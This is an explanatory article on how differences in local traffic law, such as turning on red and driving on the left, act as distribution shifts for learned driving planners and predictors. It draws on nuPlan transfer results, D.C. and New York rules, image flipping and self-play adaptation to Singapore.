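# Local traffic rules as a distribution shift for learned driving models

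## How driving models learn, and who makes traffic rules

A learned driving model is a program that steers a car, or forecasts how other people will steer theirs, from patterns in recorded or simulated traffic. Developers usually train such a model on a few cities and then want to use it in others. This causes a distribution shift, meaning that the situations the model encounters in use differ from those in its training data. Some of the differences are visible, such as narrower streets or more cyclists, but others are legal. Traffic rules change at borders, so a move that is legal at a junction in one city can be an offence at an identical-looking junction in the next. The rules depend on the jurisdiction, which is the country, state or city whose traffic law applies at a given spot, and a camera image rarely shows which jurisdiction the car is in.

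### What goes into a driving model and what comes out

An automated car has to forecast what everyone around it will do and choose its own path, several times a second. The predictor is the model or module that makes the forecasts, and the planner chooses the path. Engineers call the automated car the ego vehicle.

Both usually work from a structured description of the scene. Perception software turns camera images and laser scans into a list of tracked road users, each with a position, heading, size and speed. The system adds the state of the traffic signals and a lane graph, which maps lanes as connected segments, usually with their direction of travel. The planner also gets a route or a goal. Some newer systems skip the list and use one model to go from camera images to a path.

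A predictor typically outputs several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each. For a van nearing a junction, it might give 0.7 to going straight on and 0.3 to turning. A planner may output a whole path, as a series of positions and headings at fixed times, which a separate controller turns into motion the car can physically perform. Or it may plan one step at a time, like the planner in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), which picks a small change in position and heading at every step from a fixed set of values.

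A mistaken local rule does harm in either the predictor or the planner. If the predictor forecasts that a van will give way when local law gives the van priority, even a sensible planner may pull out in front of it. Neither module normally has an input that specifies local law, so the model has to rely on cues, meaning anything in its input that could indicate which rule applies, such as a sign, a lane arrow, the side on which oncoming cars pass, or map coordinates.

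### Copying drivers, then practising in simulation

The simplest way to train a planner is behavior cloning, in which the model learns to copy the recorded actions of human drivers. Each recording is a series of pairs of an observation *o* (what surrounded the car) and an action *a* (what the driver did next). Training adjusts the model to maximize the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all pairs, where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the model gives to the driver's action given the observation.

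Suppose drivers in Boston regularly swing left around double-parked delivery vans. The clone will swing left too, but it may have learned either "move left" or "move towards the middle of the road". Both rules fit the Boston recordings, because moving left there means moving towards the middle. In Singapore, traffic keeps left and the van stands at the left kerb, so moving towards the middle means moving right.

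Using a model in a new place without training it on that place is called zero-shot transfer. Wang and colleagues ran a planner trained on Boston in simulated Singapore traffic, and it reached its goal in 42% of runs.

They then improved it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) in which copies of one policy drive among each other in simulation. A policy, in this usage, is a planner that maps each observation to an action. The simulator used Singapore's lane map, plus rough figures for speed limits and traffic density. A simple generator placed cars on the map and gave each a destination, eight times over for each of 3,200 map segments, which made 25,600 practice scenes. No recording of a Singapore driver entered the training. The reward at each step was

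reward = 1.0 × (reached the goal) − 0.75 × (collided) − 0.75 × (left the road),

where each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. After this practice the success rate rose above 90%. A separate realism score, which compares the simulated driving with that of real Singapore drivers, went from 0.679 to about 0.765.

That reward has no term for traffic law. Anything the policy learned about Singapore's side of the road came from the map, from where the cars started and were heading, and from the penalty for hitting other cars. To keep the driving human-like, Wang and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows when the new policy drops actions that the Boston policy rated as likely. This second penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It preserves smooth braking but also Boston habits, so its weight has to be small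 enough for training in the new city to override them.

Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of runs in which the car comes within a set distance of its goal in time. By that definition alone, a trip in which the car ran a red light would still count as a success.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test plays back a recorded drive, which the planner cannot affect, and measures how close the planner's proposed path comes to the one the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next. If a planner enters a roundabout half a second too early, the open-loop test records a small distance error and continues the playback as if the car had waited. In a closed-loop test, the car is now in the roundabout with another vehicle approaching fast.

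Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) compared a cloned planner called UrbanDriver with a hand-written one that follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clone scored 0.90 in open loop and the hand-written planner 0.30. In closed loop, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements, the clone scored 0.68 and the hand-written planner 0.73.

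This happens because errors build up. A small steering error puts the clone somewhere no recorded driver had been, which makes its next action a poorer guess and further errors more likely. Adding artificially disturbed examples to the training data helps, but Karnchanachari and colleagues found that it did not close the gap.

They ran a second kind of closed-loop test, in which the other cars react to the ego vehicle. The hand-written planner led by 0.76 to 0.67, but the simulated cars used much the same formula as that planner, which may have raised its score. The same formula drives the simulated cars in every city, so this kind of test mostly leaves out local differences in how people drive at junctions.

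### Who makes the rules

Internationally, traffic rules are based on two United Nations treaties, the Convention on Road Traffic signed in Geneva in 1949 and its successor signed in Vienna in 1968. The Vienna convention replaces the Geneva one between countries that have joined both. The United States has joined only the Geneva convention. The treaties are meant to give drivers who cross a border a broadly familiar system, and they rely more on general principles than on detailed rules. For example, both require traffic to keep to the same side throughout a country, without specifying which side. Under the Vienna convention, a country's rules of the road must conform "in substance" to the treaty's, and the country may add rules that do not conflict with them. The Vienna convention also has an article on priority at junctions.

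The Vienna convention requires domestic law to set maximum speeds for all roads but gives no figures, which leaves the choice to lower levels of government. In the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, the British Parliament set a limit of 30 miles per hour on "restricted roads", which in England and Wales are generally roads with street lamps no more than 200 yards apart. This is a default rule, one that applies unless a sign, signal or marking indicates otherwise. Wales lowered its default to 20 in September 2023, while England kept 30. Local authorities can also issue orders for particular streets, and several London boroughs have used them to set a limit of 20 on nearly all the streets they manage.

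So on a lit street with no speed signs, a driver could do 30 mph in Chester but, after the Welsh change, only 20 mph in Wrexham, a few miles away. Lamp posts are a cue to the limit in both towns, but the limit they indicate is different. A rule shift is a change of place that alters the correct action in an otherwise identical scene.

The United States has no federal code of driving rules, though federal standards cover the look and use of signs and signals. Each state writes its own vehicle code, often borrowing from a voluntary model text, and cities add ordinances where the state allows it. Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas therefore have three different vehicle codes. Singapore is a city-state with a single code.

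### nuPlan, the usual test bed

Wang and colleagues used nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator for testing planners, whose data come from those four cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that it contains 1,282 hours of driving, 128 of them with camera and laser data, and detailed maps of lanes, crossings and stop lines. People drove the cars throughout, so that a planner would not copy another machine's faults. The recordings include no night driving or heavy rain.

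The human drivers had instructions to drive naturally and safely, so the data reflects custom as well as law. The first paper on the dataset, *NuPlan* (2021), lists each city's peculiarities: double parking in Boston, crowded casino forecourts in Las Vegas, a "custom precedence pattern for left turns at intersections" in Pittsburgh, and driving on the left in Singapore.

nuPlan's software infers the state of traffic lights from the movement of cars instead of recording the signals directly. It labels a light green if cars are crossing the junction in the direction that the light controls, and red if cars are slowing or standing at the line. A driver who lawfully turns right on red moves much like one with a green light, so some labels could be wrong exactly where local law matters. Karnchanachari and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

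The nuPlan dataset is useful for studying transfer because one organisation gathered all the data, with the same model of car and the same labelling software. Researchers can train on one city and test on another without worrying that a change of sensors or file format explains the result. The data covers three American cities and one city with left-hand traffic, so they can also compare a move within one country with a move to a country that drives on the other side of the road.

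Karnchanachari and colleagues ran that comparison. They trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities:

| Test city | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The closed-loop scores are a weighted average multiplied by the results of four checks. The average covers safe following time, progress along the route, speed-limit compliance and comfort. The checks are whether the car avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable surface, makes progress and keeps out of oncoming lanes. A multiplier of 0.5 for straying into an oncoming lane halves the score. Compliance with red lights and priority rules is not scored separately.

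Singapore comes last in every column, and Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute this to its left-hand traffic. That is plausible, since a car that keeps right there drives into the oncoming lane. But with replayed traffic, the planner's score fell by 0.34 from Las Vegas to Singapore and by 0.18 from Las Vegas to Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right. A drop more than half as large can therefore occur without a change of side, and in open loop the proportion is nearer four fifths. Road layout, traffic density and local custom also differ between these cities, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

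Performance varies by city even for a planner that relies far less on copying. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan et al., 2024) combines a rule-based planner with a learned model of how surrounding drivers react. The planner scored above 97% in Las Vegas and 92% in Pittsburgh in closed-loop tests. nuPlan is useful for detecting that a planner fails to transfer, but less useful for finding out why, because only one of its cities has left-hand traffic.

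### London in 2026

The question became practical in London in September 2026, when Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in 15 cars, each with a supervisor on board (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026). The cars hold ordinary private hire licences, which require a human, and Popa (2026) noted in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody had yet used the separate permit route for driverless services. The American company Waymo had staff drive tens of thousands of miles in London, trained its system in a simulated version of the city, and then started autonomous driving with specialists at the wheel. By November it still lacked a driverless permit, and Auto Express did not expect its public launch before 2027 (*Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). About 24 cars from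 the Chinese company Baidu were being tested in the borough of Brent. Their operator was working with Transport for London on how the vehicles follow traffic rules, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Transport for London must consent before the government can permit a driverless service in the city. The operators' safety claims rest on studies in American cities, and the London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that they would apply to London's roads (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

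## Turning on red and the kind of shift a local rule causes

In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after coming to a full stop. In London, where traffic keeps left, the equivalent left turn on red is an offence. A planner trained only to imitate American drivers would not have learned to wait for the green before making that turn. Turning on red is a convenient first case because the rule is narrow and the junction can look identical on both sides of a border. The default even differs within some metropolitan areas.

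### Where drivers may turn on red

California introduced right turns on red in 1947. Most other states followed in the 1970s, after a 1975 federal energy law tied funding to the rule to save the fuel that cars burn while idling. By 1977, 44 states had adopted the rule or were adopting it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to lift DC's 'right turn on red' ban* (2026). The federal pressure helps explain why state codes agree so closely on this point.

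Maryland's rule, quoted in a 2026 bill in the Maryland General Assembly, is typical. A driver facing a steady red signal must stop and may then "cautiously" enter the junction to turn right, or to turn left from one one-way street onto another, unless a sign prohibits the turn.

New York State has nearly the same rule, except in cities of a million people or more, and only New York City is that large. The state tells drivers on its road-safety pages that such cities prohibit the turn unless a sign permits it, so the default reverses at the city line. Broadway runs from the Bronx, in New York City, into the separate city of Yonkers. At a red light with no turn-on-red sign, a driver may turn right in Yonkers but must wait in the Bronx. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same contrast with New York and San Francisco.

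The full statute, in the New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signal indications*, sets further conditions that a planner would need. The turning driver must yield to pedestrians in the crosswalk and to other traffic lawfully using the junction. A red arrow forbids the movement it points to, even where a round red light would allow it. A school bus carrying pupils may never go on red. Whether a vehicle may turn on red therefore depends on the shape of the light and the type of vehicle as well as on the city.

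Quebec also allows a right turn on red after a stop, but not on the island of Montreal, so the rule changes when a car crosses a bridge to or from the island. Germany forbids the turn unless a small plate with a green arrow is fixed beside the red lamp, and even then the driver must stop first. A lit green arrow, by contrast, is an ordinary green light for one direction and requires no stop. If perception software mistook the plate for a lit arrow, the planner would skip the stop even if it had the correct German rule.

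Britain and Japan forbid turning on red by default, though a lit green arrow can let one stream of traffic go. Japan also has a blue-and-white arrow plate that permits a left turn on red at particular junctions. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) is a test of local traffic rules for models that take images and text and answer in text. It describes turning on red as generally prohibited in Japan, Britain and Singapore, and as permitted under most conditions in China and the United States.

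### The ban in Washington, D.C.

The rule in a given city can be hard to establish. In 1979, Washington, D.C. gave in to federal pressure to allow right turns on red and, according to the Washington Examiner, spent $250,000 on "No Turn on Red" signs at 3,100 traffic lights. The January 2025 text of *RIGHT TURN ON RED* in the D.C. Municipal Regulations still allowed the turn by default. It provides for one list of intersections where the turn is always forbidden and another where it is forbidden only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

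The D.C. Council's *Safer Streets Amendment Act of 2022* (2022) was to end the general permission to turn on red on January 1, 2025. Drivers could then turn on red only where the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) had put up a sign allowing it. DDOT could put up a sign only if it found that the turn would improve safety at that intersection, and it had to publish a list of these intersections with its reasons. But a later section of the act suspended the ban until an approved budget included its cost.

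DDOT opposed a citywide ban because it wanted to judge each intersection separately, as it had in 2019 when it put up signs at about 100 of them. FOX 5's *DC bans right turns at red lights in 2025* reported that DDOT's director, Sharon Kershbaum, said the Council had not found the $385,000 needed for signs at the city's borders. She expected DDOT to enforce the ban at only about half of the city's 1,600 intersections. Just before the ban was due to start, Beaujon (2024) reported in *DC's Kinda-Sorta Ban of Right Turns on Red Begins January 1* that every intersection with a ban would have a sign, and that drivers could turn on red wherever there was no sign. DDOT had no map of the signed intersections to offer.

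In April 2026 the D.C. Council still listed the city's ban on right turns on red as unfunded, yet in May the Washington Examiner described these turns as banned at most of the city's intersections. In July the Council's *Subject to Funding Legislation quarterly report* (2026) listed the ban as repealed in the budget support act for the 2027 fiscal year. A developer who relied on the Examiner article, or who read the 2022 act without its section on funding, would program the wrong default.

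The signs may not be permanent either. In March 2026, a U.S. House committee voted 21 to 19 for a bill that would stop Washington, D.C., from posting signs against right turns on red, according to WTOP's *House panel gives green light to bill to eliminate DC traffic cameras* (2026). WTOP expected the bill to fail in the Senate, but if it became law, a map of signed intersections could quickly go out of date.

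### Rule shift and covariate shift

Two quantities describe the recorded driving. The first, p(*s*), is how often each scene *s* occurs, where *s* is the scene as the model receives it. The second, p(*a* | *s*, *z*), is how often drivers in jurisdiction *z* take action *a* when they meet scene *s*.

A covariate shift changes p(*s*) but not the correct move in each scene. Suppose a developer trains a planner in Yonkers and moves it to Buffalo. Both cities are in New York State and have fewer than a million people, so the law on turning is the same. But snow is much more common in Buffalo, and the planner may drive badly there because its training data includes too little of it. The developer can collect more snowy scenes or give extra weight to those already in the training set. Both remedies work because every example from Yonkers is still correct in Buffalo.

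A rule shift changes p(*a* | *s*, *z*) while the scene stays the same. If a developer moves the planner from Yonkers to the Bronx, its recordings of drivers turning right on red at junctions with no sign about the turn now show something illegal. Reweighting those recordings or adding more from Yonkers does not make them correct examples for the Bronx.

Most moves between cities involve both kinds of shift. Karnchanachari and colleagues' Las Vegas planner scored lower when they tested it in Pittsburgh. Turning on red cannot have caused the drop, because Nevada and Pennsylvania both allow it, but other rules may have contributed.

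### What a model learns from pooled data

Developers often pool recordings from several cities and train one model on all of them. If nothing in the input indicates the jurisdiction, the best the model can do is to match the average driver. By the law of total probability, that average is

p(*a* | *s*) = Σ_z p(*z* | *s*) p(*a* | *s*, *z*),

where p(*z* | *s*) is the share of the examples of scene *s* that come from jurisdiction *z*. This is the pooled policy.

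Training leads there because of what it optimizes. Behavior cloning maximizes the log probability of the recorded actions, which is the same as minimizing the average log loss, −log π(*a* | *s*). For any model π, that average can be split into two terms:

average log loss = H(*a* | *s*) + average over *s* of D( p(*a* | *s*) ‖ π(*a* | *s*) ).

H(*a* | *s*) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the action is once the scene is known. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wang and colleagues used to keep their Singapore planner close to the Boston one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training cannot change the entropy, so it pushes the divergence towards zero and π towards the pooled policy.

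A model that also receives *z* can get the loss down to H(*a* | *s*, *z*). The extra loss from not having *z* is therefore

H(*a* | *s*) − H(*a* | *s*, *z*) = I(*a*; *z* | *s*),

the conditional mutual information between action and jurisdiction. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits that the jurisdiction adds, on average, to what the scene already indicates about the action. It can also be written as the average divergence between what drivers do in each place, p(*a* | *s*, *z*), and the pooled policy p(*a* | *s*). It is zero only if drivers act alike in every jurisdiction that shares a scene.

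An invented example gives a sense of the size. Half the data come from Place A, where drivers turn on red in 80% of eligible cases, and half from Place B, where 2% do. A case is eligible if the driver at the front of the queue wants to turn right, the way is clear of cars and pedestrians, and there is no sign. The pooled model gives turning a probability of

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41,

which is far too low for Place A and far too high for Place B.

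The entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability *p* is h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). So the missing information is

h(0.41) − ½[h(0.80) + h(0.02)] = 0.9765 − ½(0.7219 + 0.1414) ≈ 0.54 bit.

The most it could be is one bit, which would require every driver to turn in Place A and none in Place B.

The car's behavior depends on how the planner uses the 0.41. If the planner picks its action at random according to the probabilities, it turns in about 410 of every 1,000 eligible cases in both places, whereas the human drivers turned in 800 in Place A and 20 in Place B. If the planner always takes the more probable action, it waits every time, which is legal in both places but slow in Place A. That result depends on how much driving the developer happened to record in each place. Once more than about 62% of the examples come from Place A, turning becomes the more probable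 action, and the planner turns on red every time, even in Place B, where doing so is illegal.

More data of the same kind does not help. The estimate of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.016 with 1,000 eligible cases and about 0.0005 with a million, but it is still wrong in both places. A larger network has the same problem, because it still gives identical inputs the same output.

How much a cue helps depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the input includes a cue, such as the design of the signal housing, that indicates the right place 90% of the time. When it indicates Place A, the recorded drivers turned in 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 72%, of cases. When it indicates Place B, they turned in about 10%. The cue supplies about 0.32 bit of the missing 0.54 bit, while giving the model *z* directly supplies all of it. With the cue, a planner that takes the more probable action will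 usually turn in Place A and wait in Place B, but it will still turn illegally in Place B in the 10% of cases where the cue is wrong.

### Signs, customs and unused permissions

The formulas describe what drivers do, so we also define L(*s*, *z*), the set of moves that are lawful in scene *s* in jurisdiction *z*. Strictly, a rule shift is a change in L. It usually comes with a change in p(*a* | *s*, *z*), the part a cloned model can learn from, but either can change without the other.

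When a "No Turn on Red" sign stands beside the traffic light, drivers must wait in both Yonkers and the Bronx. If the model's input includes the sign, L is the same in both places, so there is no rule shift in that scene and the model does not need *z*. The rule does shift when there is no sign, because the default rule then applies, and it permits turning on red in Maryland but prohibits it in New York City.

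It also matters whether the model's input includes the sign. A planner that works from a lane map and a list of tracked road users gets no information about a turn-on-red sign unless someone has added it. Without that information, a junction with a sign and a junction without one can be the same *s*, so that nothing in the input explains why drivers wait at one and go at the other. The input would also need to include the time for a model to follow the part-time bans in D.C.'s regulations.

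Even if D.C. had paid for the border signs, they would not have been enough for many driving models. A person who passes such a sign can remember it for the whole visit, but these models receive only the last few seconds of the scene, so the sign has dropped out of the input by the first junction. Their developers would have to store the jurisdiction separately and supply it at every junction.

In other cases the law is the same in two places but driving customs differ. DDOT's *What is automated photo enforcement?* lists a $100 fine both for turning right on red where that is prohibited and for failing to stop completely before a permitted turn. If most drivers in one city roll through permitted turns at walking pace, while most drivers in another stop as the law requires, the mutual information between action and jurisdiction is well above zero even though L is identical. A planner that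 learned the rolling turn would break the law in both cities.

Visitors also bring driving habits from elsewhere. Kershbaum pointed out that many cars in D.C. come from Maryland and Virginia, "where it's OK to turn right on red", according to the Washington Examiner's *DC's right-on-red ban does not have funds to be enforced*. Scott Perry, the Pennsylvania congressman who sponsored the House bill, argued that it is unfair to fine visitors for a turn that is legal in their home states, WTOP reported. Recordings made in one jurisdiction therefore contain some driving learned in another. Even with a real ban, D.C. data would probably show a fair number of turns on red.

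The law can also change without drivers changing what they do. If a city lifts its ban on turning on red but drivers keep waiting out of habit, a cloned planner cannot learn the new permission, because nobody demonstrates it. This does little harm, since waiting is still legal. If the city instead introduces a ban and drivers ignore it, the clone learns to turn illegally, and the recordings look the same before and after the ban. Kershbaum feared something similar in D.C., saying it was not safe to assume that, without signs, drivers would know about the ban and comply.

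Recorded driving is therefore useful evidence about a local rule, but to be sure what the rule is, someone has to read the law and check that it is in force.

### What goes wrong in the planner and in the predictor

The gap between law and practice matters because the planner should stay within L(*s*, *z*), while the predictor should match p(*a* | *s*, *z*), including illegal moves. In Place B, where 2% of drivers turn illegally, the planner should never turn on red, but the predictor should still assign a 2% probability to another driver doing so. A developer who uses one model for both jobs has to separate these two targets, for example by removing illegal moves from the planner's options.

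A planner with the wrong rule either turns illegally or waits needlessly. An illegal turn is the more serious error, because it can send the car through a crosswalk while pedestrians have the walk signal, in a city where they do not expect turning cars. Waiting is legal, because turning on red is optional where it is allowed, but it delays the car and irritates the drivers behind it.

Waiting is always lawful, so a developer could stop the planner from ever turning on red. I think this is a reasonable fallback for a new city, and it needs no knowledge of local law.

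 It does nothing for the predictor, however, because the other drivers will go on turning.

When the ego vehicle approaches a junction on green, a car to its right may be waiting at a red light to turn right into the ego vehicle's lane. That driver must yield, but people misjudge gaps, and some edge forward while they look. A predictor trained where everyone waits for green would assign almost no probability to the car moving on red, so the planner would not slow down. A predictor can also make the opposite error, predicting that cars in the Bronx will pull out when they will stay put. The ego vehicle then brakes unnecessarily, which may surprise the driver behind.

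A predictor trained only in Place B gives a probability of 0.02 to a driver turning on red. When a driver in Place A does so, the predictor's log loss is 5.6 bits, compared with 0.3 bit for a predictor trained in Place A.

The predictor also has to distinguish between kinds of road user. In Buffalo, a car at the front of the queue may well turn on red, but a school bus carrying pupils must not. D.C.'s 2022 act separately allowed cyclists to turn right on red after a complete stop, and that provision did not depend on funding. If the ban on motor vehicles turning on red had taken effect, a cyclist at a red light with no sign could have stopped and then turned right, while a driver waiting alongside could not.

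### When the recorded signal is wrong

A model can learn a rule about red lights only if the data correctly show when the light was red. Because nuPlan's software infers the signal from the movement of cars, a lawful turn on red can be labelled as a turn on green. The label then depends on the action that the model is supposed to learn to predict from it.

For the invented example, the table shows the share of drivers who appear to turn on red under different labelling faults, assuming that everyone who wants to turn right does so when the light is green.

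| Labels in the data | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 2% |
| One in ten "red" labels is really a green light | 82% | 12% |
| Nine in ten turns on red are labelled green | 29% | 0.2% |
| No labels, with the light red in half the cases (share turning on any colour) | 90% | 51% |

Random errors make drivers in Place B look six times as likely to turn on red as they are, because some ordinary turns on green are recorded as turns on red. Labels inferred from movement have the opposite effect. Of 100 eligible cases in Place A, 80 drivers turn on red, and the software labels 72 of those turns green. That leaves 8 turns among the 28 cases still recorded as red, so a planner trained on these labels would mostly wait at red lights where local drivers mostly turn. Without any labels, the two places still differ, but the difference looks like a general tendency to turn, unrelated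 to the signal. The true error rate in nuPlan may be much lower than the nine in ten used in this example.

Reading the light from camera images avoids the circularity but introduces other mistakes. For GEODRIVE-BENCH, Ma and colleagues had a large model describe driving scenes and write multiple-choice questions from the descriptions. They found that 11% of the candidate questions were wrong. The most common cause was a misjudged traffic light or signal state, which accounted for 42% of the failures. The model made these mistakes even though it had the country's name, the local rules and accurate outlines of the objects in the scene. Ma and colleagues chose scenes in which local rules matter, so the rate may not carry over to ordinary recordings.

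Cross traffic provides a partial check on signal labels. A signal rarely gives green to a right-turning driver and to traffic from that driver's left at the same time, since both would enter the same lane. If a recording labels the turning car's signal green while cars from the left are steadily crossing the intersection, the driver was probably turning on red.

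## Driving on the left or on the right

Switching the side of the road changes where a car should be on almost every two-way street and the path it should take through most turns, whereas a ban on turning on red changes one move at one kind of junction. Traffic drives on the right in the United States, mainland China and most of Europe, and on the left in Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore.

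Nearly every country drives on one side throughout, so a developer could indicate the side to the model with one extra bit of input. This would not help a model trained only in countries that drive on the right, because the bit would have the same value in every training example and the model could not learn what the other value means.

Such a model still receives many cues. Oncoming cars pass on one side, parked cars face a certain way, and a lane graph usually gives each lane's direction of travel. If the input includes lane directions, a street in Boston and a street in Singapore never produce quite the same input, and "follow the direction of the lane" is correct in both cities. Strictly speaking, there is then no rule shift, because no scene has two different correct moves. But, as with the double-parked vans, a clone could learn either that rule or "keep right" from the Boston recordings,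 and one that learns "keep right" will fail in Singapore.

### The mirror argument

Left-hand traffic looks like right-hand traffic in a mirror. A developer with a planner that works well in Boston might therefore try to use it in Singapore without further training, by mirroring its inputs and outputs.

Let *M* be the reflection. In coordinates fixed to the car, with *x* pointing ahead and *y* to the left, *M* turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, −*y*) and reverses the sign of every change in heading. Doing it twice restores the original. The planner for left-hand traffic is then

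π_left(*a* | *s*) = π_right(*Ma* | *Ms*).

Suppose a car in Singapore is waiting to turn right across oncoming traffic. After reflection, the turn becomes a left turn across oncoming traffic, a familiar manoeuvre in Boston. The Boston planner produces a path that curves left, and the second reflection makes it curve right.

For this to work in general, four things have to be true:

1. **The law reflects.** If a move is lawful in a right-hand scene, its mirror image is lawful in the mirrored scene. In the earlier notation, L(*Ms*, left) = *M* L(*s*, right).
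2. **The streets reflect.** A mirrored Singapore contains roughly the same mix of roads and traffic as Boston.
3. **The car reflects.** It handles the same way to the left as to the right.
4. **The data reflects.** Software can flip everything in the input without creating something that no real road would contain.

The assumption about the car causes little trouble in simulation. Wang and colleagues trained a planner that picks its changes in position and heading from grids that extend equally far in both directions, so every action has an exact mirror image.

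Much of traffic law is also mirrored between countries that drive on the right and those that drive on the left. Drivers overtake on the opposite side. The turn across oncoming traffic is a left turn in the United States and a right turn in Britain. Traffic goes around a roundabout anticlockwise in countries that drive on the right and clockwise in those that drive on the left.

Mirroring a planner does not account for every difference in traffic rules. A mirrored American planner would turn left on red in Singapore, where the default rule prohibits it. Switching the side of the road that people drive on also does not always reverse which driver has priority at an unsigned junction.

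Mirroring a map does not change lane widths or traffic density, and Boston and Singapore differ in both. Wang and colleagues show a planner trained on Boston data running off the road in Singapore because the lanes are narrower than in Boston. Traffic is also lighter in Singapore. The densities they fitted to the nuPlan recordings average about 0.81 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Boston and 0.45 in Singapore.

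### Reflected camera images

A list of positions and headings can be mirrored cleanly to convert between left-hand and right-hand driving, but any writing in a mirrored photograph is backwards.

Developers of camera-based systems have flipped images for years, usually for reasons other than adapting a model to drive on the other side of the road. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes flipping each frame from the centre camera with a probability of one half and reversing the sign of the steering angle, so that the training set has about equal numbers of left and right bends. The method does not flip frames from the side cameras, because flipping swaps the left and right viewpoints.

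In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used flipping to prepare a model for the other side of the road. Their main model was PilotNet, a small network that computes a steering angle directly from a camera image. They trained one copy on American recordings and another on the same recordings flipped, then tested both on Australian highways. They also fine-tuned each copy (trained it further) on Australian data drawn from about five hours of highway driving.

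The flipped model was the worst of the four without fine-tuning, with a mean squared error of 930, or a typical error of about 30 degrees. Fine-tuning made it the best, at 3.51, or about 2 degrees. Mehraban and colleagues attribute the poor result without fine-tuning to reversed signs, reversed text and other features that look wrong when mirrored. They think the flipped images still gave the model a useful introduction to lanes on the left, and that fine-tuning then corrected the errors.

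The first result may have a simpler explanation. The flipped model tended to steer in the opposite direction to the Australian driver. The line fitted to its predictions had a slope of −0.47, where a perfect model would have 1. Flipping the images without reversing the steering angles would produce this pattern, and the description of the training data mentions flipping only the images. But the unflipped American model also had a negative slope, of −0.18, so the American and Australian recordings may instead use opposite signs for left and right.

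This is an open-loop test of steering on highways, with no junctions or turns across oncoming traffic. Even the best model had a slope of only 0.44, so it steered much less than the driver. The experiment supports flipping as a first step before local training, but it is poor evidence about whether flipping could replace local training. Structured inputs allow a fairer test of that.

### Practising on Singapore's map

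Wang and colleagues ran such a test alongside their main method, NOMAD ("NO data Map-based self-play for Autonomous Driving"), which raised the success rate in Singapore from 42% to over 90%. The mirror test uses the same data and starting policy as NOMAD.

From each city, they drew 4,000 nuPlan scenarios of nine seconds each and set aside 800 of them for testing. Behavior cloning on the other 3,200 Boston scenarios produced the starting policy, π⁰. Self-play on Singapore's map then adapted it, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding and leaving the road. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

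J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ · E[ (1/*H*) Σ_t D( π⁰(· | *o_t*) ‖ π_θ(· | *o_t*) ) ].

Here θ denotes the network's weights, *o_t* is the car's observation at step *t*, and *H* is the number of steps. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, multiplied by λ = 0.08, for lowering the probability of actions that were likely under the Boston policy.

The first term comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

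J_PPO(θ) = E[ min( *qA*, clip(*q*, 0.8, 1.2) *A* ) ], where *q* = π_θ(*a* | *o*) / π_old(*a* | *o*).

*A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Clipping keeps training stable by removing any benefit from moving an action's probability more than 20% from its previous value in one round of updates.

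Suppose that on a Singapore street π⁰, with its Boston habits, assigns a probability of 0.9 to drifting right and 0.1 to staying left, and that the new policy reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.14. Training rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of one, so this penalty is small compared with a typical advantage. The policy can therefore stop keeping right where that increases its reward, but it tends to retain Boston habits that don't reduce its reward in Singapore.

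Training took a billion simulated steps and 72 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip. These are the results on the 800 Singapore test scenarios:

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.30% | 0.4074 |
| Constant velocity | 19.45% | 0.6147 |
| Clone trained in Boston (π⁰) | 42.25% | 0.6795 |
| Clone trained in Singapore | 55.49% | 0.7011 |
| NOMAD, Boston to Singapore | 87.28–94.27% | 0.7570–0.7697 |
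| Recorded human actions, rounded to the policy's grid | 88.26% | 0.8056 |

NOMAD's results are given as a range because Wang and colleagues saved many versions of it during training, and those with higher success tended to have slightly lower realism. The human drivers score below 100% only because rounding their movements to the grid takes some of them off course.

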